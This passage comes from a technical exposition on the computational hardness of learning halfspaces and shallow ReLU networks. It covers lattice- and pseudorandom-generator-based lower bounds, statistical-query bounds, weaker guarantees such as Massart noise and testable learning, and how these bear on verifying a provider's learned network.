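An intersection of k halfspaces labels an input 1 if all k halfspaces do, and 0 otherwise. On a plane, three halfspaces can cut out a triangle. A network with k hidden threshold neurons computes such a function if its output neuron computes AND. With ReLUs, each hidden neuron can output how far the input lies outside one of the k halfspaces, or 0 if the input lies inside it. The output unit adds up these values and gives the label 1 only if the total is practically zero. The provider's networks can therefore compute any intersection of 20 halfspaces on inputs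 of finite precision.

Klivans and Sherstov's *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* proves that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn intersections of n^c halfspaces in n dimensions, for any constant c > 0. The theorem holds in the realizable case and covers improper learners. It also rules out polynomial-time learners that achieve a loss only slightly below 1/2.

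The proof uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. In one of the systems, designed by Regev, the private key is the secret vector of an LWE problem and the public key is a list of LWE samples. To encrypt the bit 0, the sender adds up a random selection of the samples modulo q. To encrypt 1, the sender does the same and then adds q/2, rounded down, to the last number. The earlier sample had q = 17, secret (3, 5), x = (4, 2) and last number 6. If the selection contains only this sample, the ciphertext is (4, 2) with 6 for the bit 0 and (4, 2) with 14 for the bit 1. The key holder subtracts the weighted sum, 22, from the last number and gets 1 and 9 modulo 17. Since 1 is close to 0 and 9 is close to 8, she recovers both bits.

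An eavesdropper can encrypt any number of random bits and use each ciphertext, paired with its bit, as a labelled example. The decryption function labels these examples correctly, apart from very rare decryption errors. If a class contains the decryption functions, an efficient learner for that class would predict the bits in new ciphertexts better than chance. That would break the system, and Regev proved that breaking it would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the underlying lattice problems on every lattice.

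Intersections of polynomially many halfspaces cannot compute this decryption function on all inputs, because parity is a special case of it. Klivans and Sherstov therefore use a non-uniform distribution of bit strings, so that the intersection has to be correct only on strings that occur. Their theorem rules out protocols that work for arbitrary data, but not protocols for one convenient distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the result with the same condition.

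### How many hidden neurons the theorems need

The constant c can be tiny, but the number of halfspaces has to grow with the number of inputs. With c = 1/2, there are 10 halfspaces for 100 inputs and 1,000 for a million. Later theorems require fewer halfspaces.

Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, requires only that the number of halfspaces grow faster than log log n. He assumes that the lattice problems take exponential time even on a quantum computer. As in his earlier work on single halfspaces, the data lie in parallel slabs along a secret direction, with alternating labels. An input has label 1 exactly when it avoids every slab with label 0. If v is the input's position along the secret direction, it avoids the slab between a and b when (v − a)(v − b) > 0. This condition is quadratic, so it becomes a halfspace when products of pairs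 of coordinates are added as extra coordinates. With k slabs to avoid, the labels are an intersection of k halfspaces. The sign of a polynomial of degree on the order of k also gives the labels, so linear programming learns these examples in n^O(k) time, and a stronger lower bound would need different data.

*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) proves hardness even if the number of halfspaces grows arbitrarily slowly, but its assumption is less established. A local pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of n bits into n^s bits, for some s > 1. Each output bit is the result of applying the same fixed rule to the seed bits at a few randomly chosen positions. The assumption is that for every s, some rule produces output that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish from coin tosses, even when given the positions.

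To turn this into a learning problem, Daniely and Vardi encode the positions as the input and use the output bit as the label. A rule that reads r bits outputs 1 on at most 2^r patterns. An AND of input bits can check whether the seed has a given pattern at the encoded positions. The label is the OR of these ANDs, which is the complement of an intersection of at most 2^r halfspaces. A learner that reads more examples requires a longer output and possibly a larger r, so the number of halfspaces in the theorem must eventually exceed every constant. The same argument gives hardness under squared error for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs.

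The provider's class has exactly 20 hidden neurons, regardless of the number of inputs. For a fixed number k of halfspaces, Daniely and Vardi show that reaching a loss of 1/10 takes at least about n^(k/11) steps, if a conjecture by Applebaum and Lovett about one specific generator is true. With k = 20 and n = 100, this is only about 4,300 steps, so the theorem gives the client little reason to doubt a provider that promises success only when opt = 0. However, Tiegel, in a version published in April 2026, writes that no polynomial-time algorithm is known even for two halfspaces on arbitrary data, and that there is no evidence of hardness for two halfspaces when the output may be improper.

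### From bit strings to Gaussian inputs

A provider might respond by limiting its promise to Gaussian inputs. Daniely and Vardi transferred hardness from bit strings to such inputs without adding noise. They start with a network f that is hard to learn on uniformly random bits and has outputs between 0 and 1. For each bit, they draw a number from a Gaussian distribution and make it positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. The new input is exactly Gaussian, and anyone can recover the bits from the signs.

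A ReLU network cannot compute the sign exactly, because its output is continuous and the sign jumps at zero. So the new network replaces the jump with a steep ramp. It also computes a penalty, which is at least 1 if any input lies on the ramp and falls to 0 once all inputs are a little further from zero. A final ReLU outputs [f − penalty]₊. If any input is on the ramp, the penalty cancels f and the output is 0. Otherwise, f receives the correct bits. The penalty depends only on the Gaussian input, so anyone with a labelled bit string can compute the new label without knowing f. A learner for the new network can therefore be used to learn f.

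This construction has three layers of ReLUs, counting the output neuron. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, remove the final ReLU for functions f that depend only on an integer with few possible values. They start from learning with rounding, a relative of LWE in which the weighted sum is rounded to a coarser scale instead of receiving a random error. Rounding is deterministic, so a network can reproduce the labels exactly. Their hardness assumption is less secure, because known proofs derive the hardness of learning with rounding from LWE only if the number of samples is limited, and Chen and colleagues need it for any polynomial number.

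### A lattice problem inside one hidden layer

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) needs only one hidden layer for its hardness result if the labels contain a little Gaussian noise. The construction starts from the same continuous version of LWE as the halfspace reduction, scaled so that the modulus is 1. It works as follows with n = 100 inputs.

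1. Each sample pairs a Gaussian input x with a number z, which is 20·(s·x) plus a tiny error, modulo 1, or uniformly random in the random version. The factor 20 is 2√n, and s is the secret direction.
2. The reduction applies a triangle wave φ to z. The wave rises from 0 to 1/4, falls to −1/4, returns to 0 and repeats with period 1. Taking 20·(s·x) modulo 1 only removes a whole number, which does not affect the wave, so φ(z) equals φ(20·(s·x) + error).
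3. The reduction adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and uses the result as the label. The wave has slope 1 or −1, so the tiny error from step 1 changes the label by no more than its own size. If the learner reads m examples and this error has a standard deviation of at most σ/(100m), the new noise hides it. The learner's chance of success then differs by less than one percentage point from its chance with purely Gaussian noise.
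4. As before, the reduction runs the learner and measures the error of its output on fresh examples.

The learner has to succeed in the secret case because a small network computes the wave. The network needs one ReLU for each bend. Between t = −1 and t = 1, the wave is

[t + 1]₊ − 2[t + 3/4]₊ + 2[t + 1/4]₊ − 2[t − 1/4]₊ + 2[t − 3/4]₊ − [t − 1]₊.

At t = 1/4, for example, this is 1.25 − 2 + 1 = 1/4. The first ReLU starts the wave with slope 1, the next four reverse the slope at the peaks and troughs, and the last ends the wave. A wave from −R to R takes 4R + 2 ReLUs. Because s·x is a standard Gaussian, it falls outside the range −5 to 5 in only about one in 1.7 million cases. A wave from −100 to 100, which takes 402 ReLUs, therefore covers 20·(s·x) for all of 10,000 examples with a failure probability below 1%. Each ReLU receives 20·(s·x) plus a constant, which is a weighted sum of the inputs,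 so one hidden layer is enough.

Suppose σ = 0.01. In the secret case, the network's squared error is σ², or 0.0001, so an agnostic learner with ε = 0.01 must return a function with an error of at most 0.0101. In the random case, φ(z) is uniform between −1/4 and 1/4 and independent of x, so the best prediction is 0, with an error of 1/48 + 0.0001, or about 0.0209. About a thousand fresh examples are enough to tell the two cases apart and solve the LWE problem.

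Assuming that no efficient quantum algorithm can approximate the shortest vector problem within a polynomial factor, Li and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm does noticeably better than a constant prediction for networks whose width grows faster than √(n·log n). In the hard cases for these networks, ε can stay at 0.01 while opt tends to zero, whereas the hard cases for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs had an opt near 1/2 and required an ε that shrinks with n. The task therefore stays hard for these networks even with a fixed ε or a constant α > 1.

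The theorem needs some noise. Under a stronger lattice assumption, Li and colleagues can make the noise much smaller than any inverse polynomial, but not zero. With exponentially small noise, an algorithm based on lattice reduction can learn a related network, a single cosine neuron. No one knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn every one-hidden-layer ReLU network from noise-free Gaussian examples. The best general algorithm that Chen and colleagues cite has a running time of k^poly(k/ε) multiplied by a polynomial in n. This is polynomial in n when k and ε are fixed, but with k = 20 and ε = 0.05, an exponent of only k/ε would make the first factor 20^400, or about 10^520.

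### Fitting a single ReLU

Without a hidden layer, the hard cases need much more noise, as in the striped labels that Diakonikolas and colleagues use for ReLU regression (fitting one ReLU with squared error). Their lower bound on the running time has a smaller exponent for ReLUs than for halfspaces. Let F be the number of stripes per unit of length. A halfspace jumps at its boundary and beats guessing by about 1/F. A ReLU only changes slope, so its correlation with the stripes is about 1/F², and it reduces the squared error by about the square of that correlation, 1/F⁴.

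Finding the secret direction takes roughly n^(F²) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The exponent F² is about 1/ε² if ε is about 1/F, and about 1/√ε if ε is about 1/F⁴. At ε = 0.01, the exponent is about 10,000 in the first case and 10 in the second. The fastest known algorithm for ReLU regression takes n^poly(1/ε) time, and Diakonikolas and colleagues cite polynomial-time algorithms with weaker guarantees.

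The table summarizes these results for learners that use random examples. In the third column, "arbitrary" means that the learner must work for every input distribution.

| Source | Architecture | Inputs | Label noise | Assumption | Improper output ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Sherstov | One hidden layer, n^c threshold neurons | Arbitrary | None | Lattice problems are hard | Yes |
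| Tiegel | One hidden layer, more than about log log n threshold neurons | Arbitrary | None | Lattice problems take exponential time | Yes |
| Daniely and Vardi | One hidden layer, any growing number of ReLUs | Arbitrary | None | Local pseudorandom generators exist | Yes |
| Daniely and Vardi | Three layers of ReLUs, counting the output | Gaussian | None | Local pseudorandom generators exist | Yes |
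| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden layers, polynomial size | Gaussian | None | Learning with rounding is hard | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | One hidden layer, polynomial size | Uniform bit strings | None | Learning with rounding is hard | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer, more than about √(n·log n) ReLUs | Gaussian | Small Gaussian noise | Shortest vector problem is hard to approximate | Yes |
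| Diakonikolas and colleagues | One ReLU | Gaussian | Arbitrary labels | LWE takes nearly exponential time | Yes |

### Provers that can choose their inputs

Feldman's proof that membership queries don't help on arbitrary distributions does not extend to the realizable case. His simulation assigns its own labels to inputs outside the sample, and perhaps no network in the class produces those labels. A protocol that is guaranteed to succeed only when opt = 0 might therefore benefit from a prover that makes queries.

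For deep enough networks, pseudorandom functions also rule out efficient learning with queries. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with its secret key, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a random function, even by querying it at inputs of its choice. If a small network computes such a function, queries don't help an efficient learner, because predicting the function's value at a new input would distinguish it from a random one, whose values at new inputs are unpredictable.

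Chen and colleagues extend this argument to Gaussian inputs. The construction with the ramp and the penalty still works because one query to f at the signs of the inputs is enough to answer a query at any real-valued input. They prove that no efficient algorithm can learn ReLU networks of a certain constant depth to a small constant squared error, even if it can query the network at any input and get noise-free answers. The proof relies on either LWE or the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in number-theoretic cryptography. An earlier theorem by Kharitonov, which Klivans and Sherstov describe, covers constant-depth networks of threshold neurons on uniformly random bits.

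These theorems rule out an honest prover that knows the input distribution and can get a label for any input, but they don't rule one out for shallow networks. This type of prover made the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol possible. Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm that uses queries to learn any one-hidden-layer ReLU network under Gaussian inputs in polynomial time. The depth at which queries stop helping is unknown, and finding it appears to depend on an old open problem about the shallowest circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions.

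### A perfect network that an efficient prover cannot find

In the realizable case, the client only needs to test the provider's network on fresh examples. She can use 2,995 examples and accept only if the network makes no errors. A perfect network always passes, while one with a loss above 0.1% passes with probability below 5%.

The encryption example shows that passing the test can depend on what the prover knows. Suppose the client's data are ciphertexts labelled with the bits they encrypt. A prover that holds the private key can write down a network that decrypts them and pass the test immediately. A prover that has only labelled examples would have to break the cryptosystem to produce a network that does better than guessing. Both provers face the same verifier and test, so improving the verifier would not help the second one.

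If the protocol promises completeness only when opt = 0, a provider that already holds a good network only needs to send it. The earlier argument that this is not enough in the agnostic case used data with random labels, on which completeness still required the client to accept, but here the client can reject such data.

### What statistical-query bounds imply for gradient methods

Cryptographic theorems apply to every efficient algorithm but rest on unproven assumptions. Lower bounds for statistical query (SQ) algorithms need no such assumptions but cover fewer algorithms. They do cover gradient descent that computes each gradient up to a small error, because a gradient is an average over the data. With squared loss, this form of gradient descent uses the labels only through averages of the label multiplied by some function of the input. Researchers call SQ algorithms with this restriction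 correlational.

For networks with two hidden layers, Gaussian inputs and no noise, Chen and colleagues prove that every SQ algorithm needs either more than polynomially many averages or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial. Estimating averages to such a small tolerance would again take more than polynomially many examples. For intersections of k halfspaces on arbitrary data, Tiegel shows that an SQ algorithm needs either a tolerance of about n^−Ω(k) or exponentially many averages. This bound is superpolynomial whenever k grows with n. For one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and no noise, the bounds that Chen and colleagues report cover only correlational algorithms.

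These theorems are good evidence that plain gradient descent fails on some networks in each class. The evidence is weaker for other methods:

- Correlational bounds can overstate the difficulty. Some families of polynomials require a huge number of correlational queries, although general SQ algorithms learn them with far fewer.
- As Daniely and Vardi point out, the SQ framework does not capture stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, because it examines training points individually.
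- Some efficient algorithms are not SQ algorithms at all. Chen and colleagues build their SQ-hard networks from parities, which Gaussian elimination learns easily from noise-free examples. Lattice reduction also solves some noise-free problems that have no efficient SQ algorithm.

A bound for real-valued networks must also account for an unrealistic kind of algorithm. Vempala and Wilmes found that a "cheating" SQ algorithm can learn a class with few queries if any two functions in the class almost never agree. This result doesn't apply to the networks of Chen and colleagues, because any two of them agree on a substantial share of inputs.

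### Random weights

All these theorems concern the worst network in a class, and the worst networks can look artificial. In the triangle-wave network, all 402 hidden neurons have the same weight vector and differ only in their constants. Many of the efficient algorithms for one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs instead assume that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. A protocol designer could add such a condition to the promise, but a client usually cannot tell whether the best network for her data meets it.

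Random weights alone don't guarantee that learning is easy. Daniely and Vardi cite their earlier theorem that improperly learning networks with one hidden layer is hard even when their weights come from a "natural" random distribution. The theorem assumes that it is hard to recognize when a random logical formula has no satisfying assignment. Its inputs are not Gaussian, so it doesn't contradict the algorithms for linearly independent weights. Chen and colleagues cite correlational SQ lower bounds for random networks whose depth grows faster than log n, with inputs drawn uniformly from the bit strings on one side of a hyperplane. A provider that wants to rely on typical weights therefore also has to restrict the input distribution.

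## Choosing a weaker guarantee that an efficient prover can meet

A provider that cannot efficiently promise a loss of opt + ε on arbitrary data can offer the client a weaker guarantee. It can promise a loss of at most a multiple of opt, return a different kind of function, assume that label errors are random, or let the client reject data that fail a test. Each option makes an efficient honest prover possible for some classes.

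### Accepting a constant multiple of opt

In the LWE construction for Gaussian inputs, the best halfspace is barely better than random guessing. If its loss is 0.48, a guarantee of 1.05·opt allows a loss of 0.504, which random guessing achieves. These cases are therefore no longer hard under a guarantee of α·opt with α slightly above 1.

*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that learns halfspaces through the origin with error at most α·opt + ε, for a constant α. The inputs must have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and their distribution must be log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its density is concave. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on convex bodies are log-concave, but distributions with several separate peaks are not.

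The algorithm minimizes the hinge loss instead of the number of errors. For weights w, a label y of +1 or −1 and a width τ, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ). This function is convex, so standard methods can minimize it, but it penalizes wrong labels far from the boundary heavily. With τ = 0.1, a wrong label at distance 2 costs 21, while an example on the boundary costs 1. A few distant wrong labels can therefore tilt the boundary. Awasthi and colleagues limit the damage by working in shrinking bands:

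1. Minimize the hinge loss on an ordinary sample to get a first halfspace.
2. Draw new examples and keep only those within a distance b of the current boundary.
3. Minimize the hinge loss on these examples, with τ proportional to b, over weight vectors close to the current one.
4. Rescale the new vector to length 1, reduce b by a constant factor and return to step 2.

All the halfspaces still under consideration assign nearly the same labels outside the band, and the band's share of the data is roughly proportional to b. A small constant error rate inside the band therefore reduces the overall error by a constant factor in each round. About log₂(1/ε) rounds are enough, or seven for ε = 0.01.

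The bands are also the reason the guarantee is a multiple of opt. Suppose 1% of the labels in Gaussian data are wrong. A band with b = 0.5 contains 38% of the data, so at most 2.6% of its labels are wrong. At b = 0.05, the band contains 4% of the data, and up to a quarter of its labels may be wrong. At b = 0.025, up to half may be wrong, and the labels may then give no information about where the boundary should be. The algorithm therefore has to stop before that point, while its error is still some multiple of 1%. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, for some constant C, if opt is below C·ε, the output disagrees with the best halfspace on at most a fraction ε of inputs. This gives a loss of at most (1 + 1/C)·opt + ε.

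The theorem does not specify C. If C were 1/2, α would be 3. The guarantee would be a loss of at most 30% plus ε when opt is 10%, and it would be worthless when opt is 17%. If the delivered network had 15% loss, the client would learn only that opt is at least 3.3%, rather than at least 10%.

Daniely showed in *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (2014) that α can be any constant above 1 if the inputs are uniform on a sphere. His method uses bands to find a fairly good halfspace, then polynomial regression to improve it near the boundary. For example, suppose the best halfspace's labels are in doubt only in a band that contains a fraction 10·opt of the data. Regression with a tolerance of 0.01 inside the band then adds only 0.1·opt to the overall loss. The tolerance does not shrink with opt, so the running time stays polynomial. However, the exponent at this tolerance is about 10,000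 if we ignore constants, so an α close to 1 requires a very long running time.

Halfspaces whose boundary misses the origin are harder, because they may label only a small fraction p of the inputs positive. An algorithm has to concentrate on the region around those inputs, where wrong labels may be 1/p times as common. If p = 1%, wrong labels that make up 0.1% of all data could make up 10% of the data in that region. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) proves that this increase is offset, because a halfspace that disagrees with the best one on a small enough fraction q of a suitable region disagrees with it on at most a constant times p·q of all inputs. The paper's algorithm reaches α·opt + ε for every halfspace and every log-concave distribution that isn't confined to a lower-dimensional subspace, even if the distribution's mean and covariance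 are unknown. It outputs a halfspace, but α is again an unspecified constant.

For ReLU regression with standard Gaussian inputs, the prover can efficiently get within a constant factor of the best squared error. Suppose the best ReLU has weights w, no constant term and squared error opt. If it fitted every label exactly, the average of y·x would be w/2, because a ReLU outputs zero for the negative half of the values of w·x. The prover can estimate w by averaging y·x over the data and doubling the result. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, errors in the labels shift the average by at most √opt, and the estimate by at most 2√opt. A change of length r in the weights changes the ReLU's output by at most r in root mean square. The estimated ReLU therefore has root-mean-square error at most √opt + 2√opt = 3√opt, and squared error at most 9·opt, apart from sampling error. The assumption about the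 inputs is essential, because Goel and colleagues proved that even a large multiplicative factor is NP-hard to achieve on arbitrary data.

With any of these algorithms, the client could do the computation herself. She could also check the provider's classifier against her own halfspace, accepting it only if its loss on fresh examples is no higher than the halfspace's. But this check compares the classifier with the best single neuron, which may be much worse than the best network with 20 hidden units. For wide enough networks, such as the triangle-wave networks of Li and colleagues, a constant factor does not help.

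### Returning a polynomial instead of a ReLU

Goel, Kanade and colleagues (2016), in *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time*, keep the additive guarantee but do not require the output to be a ReLU. They assume that the input vectors and the ReLU's weight vector have length at most 1, but the labels and the distribution of inputs within the unit ball may be arbitrary. Their algorithm learns a single ReLU to within ε of the lowest squared error in time 2^O(1/ε) multiplied by a polynomial in n.

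Since both vectors have length at most 1, the weighted sum t = w·x lies between −1 and 1. A polynomial can approximate the ReLU, [t]₊, throughout this interval. For example, t²/2 + t/2 + 1/16 is never more than 1/16 away from it, and a polynomial of degree on the order of 1/ε can stay within ε. Substituting w·x for t gives a polynomial in the inputs, so some polynomial of this degree is almost as good as the best ReLU. Finding the best polynomial with bounded coefficients is a convex problem, unlike finding the best ReLU.

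With 100 inputs and degree 20, a polynomial has about 3 × 10^22 coefficients, too many to write down. A kernel method avoids this. The best polynomial is determined by one weight for each training example, and the algorithm needs only inner products between the expanded versions of the examples, in which every product of inputs is a separate coordinate. With a suitable scaling of these coordinates, the inner product for x and x′ is

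1 + (x·x′) + (x·x′)² + … + (x·x′)^20.

The computer calculates x·x′ from the original 100 numbers and then takes its powers. 10,000 examples require about 50 million such values. The number of examples needed depends on the size of the coefficients, which can grow exponentially with the degree. This growth produces the factor 2^O(1/ε). The running time is polynomial in n as long as ε is at least about 1/log n.

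The same method fails for halfspaces on arbitrary data because a halfspace jumps from one label to the other. A polynomial of limited degree can't approximate the halfspace closely near the jump, and most of the data may lie there.

The honest prover runs the kernel method and returns a function made up of training examples and their weights. Because it doesn't have to output an actual ReLU, the prover avoids the lower bound that would make its running time exponential in 1/ε². The client gets a predictor with near-optimal squared error, but it is larger than a neuron and harder to interpret.

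The length restriction can greatly increase the running time. If each of 100 inputs lies between −1 and 1, the input vector can have length 10. Dividing the inputs by 10 makes it fit, but also divides the ReLU's outputs by 10 and squared errors by 100. A tolerance of 0.05 in the original units becomes 0.0005, so 2^(1/ε) rises from 2^20 to 2^2000. Goel, Kanade and colleagues show that some increase of this kind is unavoidable. They consider n-bit inputs, whose length as vectors can reach √n, and a learner that must limit both false positives and its loss on positive labels. If the learner's running time were polynomial in n for every fixed ε, it could also learn sparse parities with noise, which computer scientists believe to be hard.

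For weighted sums of k ReLUs, Goel, Kanade and colleagues prove a running time of 2^O(√k/ε) times a polynomial in the same model with limited false positives. With k = 20, ε = 0.05 and a constant of 1, the first factor is about 10^27. This is impractical, but far less than the running time of the corresponding proper algorithm, whose exponent includes k⁵/ε². The result does not cover the provider's network, which ends in a threshold unit. Even without such a unit, two ReLUs can create a jump if the inputs are long. For bit strings and whole-number weights, [w·x]₊ − [w·x − 1]₊ is 0 or 1, so it computes a halfspace exactly. Learning the difference of two ReLUs on such data is then as hard as learning a halfspace.

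### Assuming that label errors are random

Under Massart noise, a member of the class gives the correct label for every input, and noise then flips each label independently with a probability that may depend on the input but never exceeds some bound below 1/2. For example, an annotator might mislabel 5% of clear images and 40% of blurred ones. If a tenth of the images are blurred, the average error rate is 8.5%. The correct classifier agrees with the annotator's label more often than not on every input, so no other classifier has a lower loss, and opt is 8.5%.

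The hardness proof for halfspaces uses striped data in which the labels contradict the best halfspace across whole stripes. Massart noise excludes this pattern because it would require a flip probability close to 1. Awasthi and colleagues describe later polynomial-time algorithms that reach opt + ε for halfspaces through the origin when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. The first required sufficiently mild noise, and an improved version allows any constant bound below 1/2 on the flip probability.

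An honest prover can run one of these algorithms, but the client has to accept a strong assumption about her data. The assumption can hold when labels are wrong because of careless annotation, but not when they follow a rule outside the class. For example, if the true boundary is curved, even the best halfspace always mislabels some inputs, so their flip probability is 1. The client usually cannot check the assumption from her examples, because if no input appears twice, she cannot tell whether a second label for the same input would have been different.

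Assuming Massart noise removes much less of the hardness for larger networks. A protocol for Massart noise must also succeed when no label is flipped, because the flip probability can be zero. Every hardness theorem for the realizable case still applies, including those for networks with one or two hidden layers.

### Testing the data before trusting the learner

The algorithms for halfspaces also depend on an assumption about the inputs, and checking it directly may be impossible. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, explain why no finite sample can establish that data are Gaussian. If the client's data came from a fixed list of 100 million points drawn in advance from a Gaussian, a sample of 1,000 would contain a repeated point with a probability of only about 0.5%, and without a repetition it would look exactly like a Gaussian sample.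 Testing directly whether n-bit strings are uniformly random is possible but needs on the order of 2^(n/2)/ε² examples, and for n = 100, 2^(n/2) is about 10^15.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed testing only what the learner needs. In testable learning, a tester examines the data and accepts or rejects, and a learner then produces a classifier. The pair has to meet two conditions:

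- for every distribution of labelled examples, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the classifier has a loss above opt + ε;
- if the inputs really follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with high probability, whatever the labels are.

This lets the client judge a loss of 15% without knowing opt. If the test passes, she knows the classifier is nearly as good as the best in the class, even if her data are not exactly Gaussian. The guarantee resembles soundness in PAC verification, but completeness is weaker because the tester may reject any data that do not follow the assumed distribution. The hardness theorems for arbitrary distributions therefore do not rule out the pair, since the tester can reject the hard cases.

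### The moment-matching test

Gollakota and colleagues base their test on moments, which are averages of products of the inputs. For a standard Gaussian vector, the averages of x₁ and x₁x₂ are 0, the averages of x₁² and x₁²x₂² are 1, and the average of x₁⁴ is 3. The procedure for halfspaces is as follows:

1. Choose a degree k, on the order of 1/ε² apart from logarithmic factors.
2. Calculate the average of every product of up to k inputs over the sample.
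3. Reject if any average differs from its Gaussian value by more than a small allowance.
4. Otherwise run polynomial regression of degree k on the sample and return the resulting classifier.

For example, data whose input coordinates are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1 match the moments of a standard Gaussian up to degree 3. They differ at degree 4, where the average of x₁⁴ is 1 instead of 3.

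Moments can limit how often a halfspace equals 1. For example, let f be 1 if x₁ exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. Then f(x) always lies between 0 and x₁²/25. If the test has confirmed that the average of x₁² is 1, the average of x₁²/25 is 0.04, so the client knows that f equals 1 on at most 4% of her data, without assuming anything else about the distribution.

Gollakota and colleagues use the same idea for every halfspace, with polynomials of higher degree. They show that each halfspace f lies between two "sandwiching" polynomials whose average gap is small on Gaussian data. The average of a polynomial depends only on moments, so if the moments of the client's data match the Gaussian's, the gap is also small on her data. Both polynomials are then close to f on average, which is all that polynomial regression needs. An ordinary approximating polynomial p would not be enough, because matching moments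 do not directly control the average of |p(x) − f(x)|, which is not a polynomial.

The test and the regression together take n^Õ(1/ε²) time, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Polynomial regression without a test takes roughly as long. The original algorithm by Rubinfeld and Vasilyan took n^Õ(1/ε⁴). At ε = 0.3, 1/ε² is about 11 and 1/ε⁴ is about 123. At ε = 0.05, even the faster method is infeasible, as is polynomial regression on its own.

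Unlike the constant-factor algorithms, this method extends well beyond one neuron. Gollakota and colleagues prove the same form of bound for any function of a constant number of halfspaces, which includes the provider's networks because each depends on at most 2^20 + 20 halfspaces. For Gaussian inputs and a fixed ε, an honest prover for the provider's class can therefore run in time polynomial in n, if it may return the sign of a polynomial. The bound treats the number of halfspaces as a constant, so the running time could be far longer for a million halfspaces than for one. In their 2026 overview of testable learning, Bun and colleagues still list fixed functions of a constant number of halfspaces as the extension beyond single halfspaces.

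For some classes, testing adds far more computation. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan consider the class of convex sets, whose members label an input 1 if it lies inside the set. Under Gaussian inputs, an ordinary agnostic learner takes n^Õ(√n/ε⁴) time, but every tester-learner pair needs 2^Ω(n). To see why, suppose the examples come from a very long hidden list of Gaussian points with random labels. In high dimensions, some convex set contains exactly the points labeled 1, so opt is 0. But a small sample from the list looks like Gaussian data with coin-toss labels, which the tester has to accept. No learner can predict the remaining labels, so the pair must draw enough examples to detect repetitions. The number needed is about the square root of the list's length, and the list can be exponentially long.

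Gollakota and colleagues prove a general version of this bound in terms of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. Larger networks can fit more random labels, so testing their data requires more examples. The moment test also requires knowing the moments of the assumed distribution in advance. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) relaxes this requirement with "universal" testers, which must accept every distribution in a family.

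### Delegating the test to the prover

The client may want the provider to calculate all these moments. She can draw the sample herself, send it to the provider, and use a protocol for delegated computation to check the averages and the regression. The provider cannot change the result without being caught, because the calculation is fixed and she supplied the data. For a fixed ε, the honest prover's running time is polynomial in n.

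However, delegation does not reduce the number of examples she must draw. For a Gaussian input, x₁^11 has a variance of about 1.4 × 10^10, so estimating its average with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1.4 trillion examples. She cannot safely use the provider's examples instead, because a dishonest provider could send perfectly Gaussian inputs unrelated to her data.

A different test could require far fewer examples. Bun and colleagues test only whether some function in a given class has a noticeably different average on the client's data than on the reference distribution. About d/ε² examples are enough for a class of VC dimension d, although the general method is not computationally efficient. They turn such tests into PAC verification protocols in which the verifier needs few examples. They also prove a partial converse, that a verification protocol with a built-in test yields such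 a test for a restricted set of distributions. This gives a lower bound on the verifier's sample size in terms of Rademacher complexity, so she needs her own data even with an unlimited prover.

Bun and colleagues also define a version of testable learning that allows multiplicative slack, with a target of α·opt + ε. Using membership queries, they obtain testable learners that output an actual halfspace or decision tree. A provider that can label inputs of its choice might therefore avoid the improper output of polynomial regression.

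### Comparing the guarantees

The table lists what each relaxation offers when the honest prover sees only random examples.

| Relaxation | What the honest prover runs | What the verifier learns | Hardness avoided | Reach beyond one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of opt | Hinge-loss minimization in shrinking bands | Loss is at most α·opt + ε, if the inputs are log-concave | LWE bound for Gaussian inputs, where opt is near 1/2 | None in the algorithms above; ruled out for some wide networks with opt near 0 |
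| Improper output and bounded weights | Kernel method, in time 2^O(1/ε)·poly(n) | Squared error is within ε of the best ReLU's, for any distribution in the unit ball | Lower bound exponential in 1/ε² for proper learners | Sums of k ReLUs in time 2^O(√k/ε)·poly(n), with false positives limited separately |
| Massart noise | Algorithms for uniform inputs on a sphere | Loss is at most opt + ε, if the assumptions about noise and inputs hold | Bounds that rely on systematically misleading labels | None in the algorithms above; theorems for opt = 0 still apply |
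| Test on the inputs | Moment test and polynomial regression, in time n^Õ(1/ε²) | Loss is at most opt + ε whenever the test passes | Bounds for arbitrary input distributions | Any function of a constant number of halfspaces |

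## Proving that no better network exists

Most of the hardness so far concerns the honest prover's first task, finding a good classifier. The prover must also convince the verifier that opt is not much lower than the classifier's loss. Goldwasser and colleagues do this for some classes with a certificate of loss, a string that helps the verifier confirm that every member of the class has loss at least ℓ. The prover sends the classifier, the certificate and ℓ in a single message. The verifier then measures the classifier's loss on fresh examples and checks the certificate against her own data.

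### Two regions in the wrong order

Increasing thresholds on a line form the simplest class with such certificates. Each threshold has a cut-off t between 0 and 1 and labels inputs below t as 0 and all others as 1.

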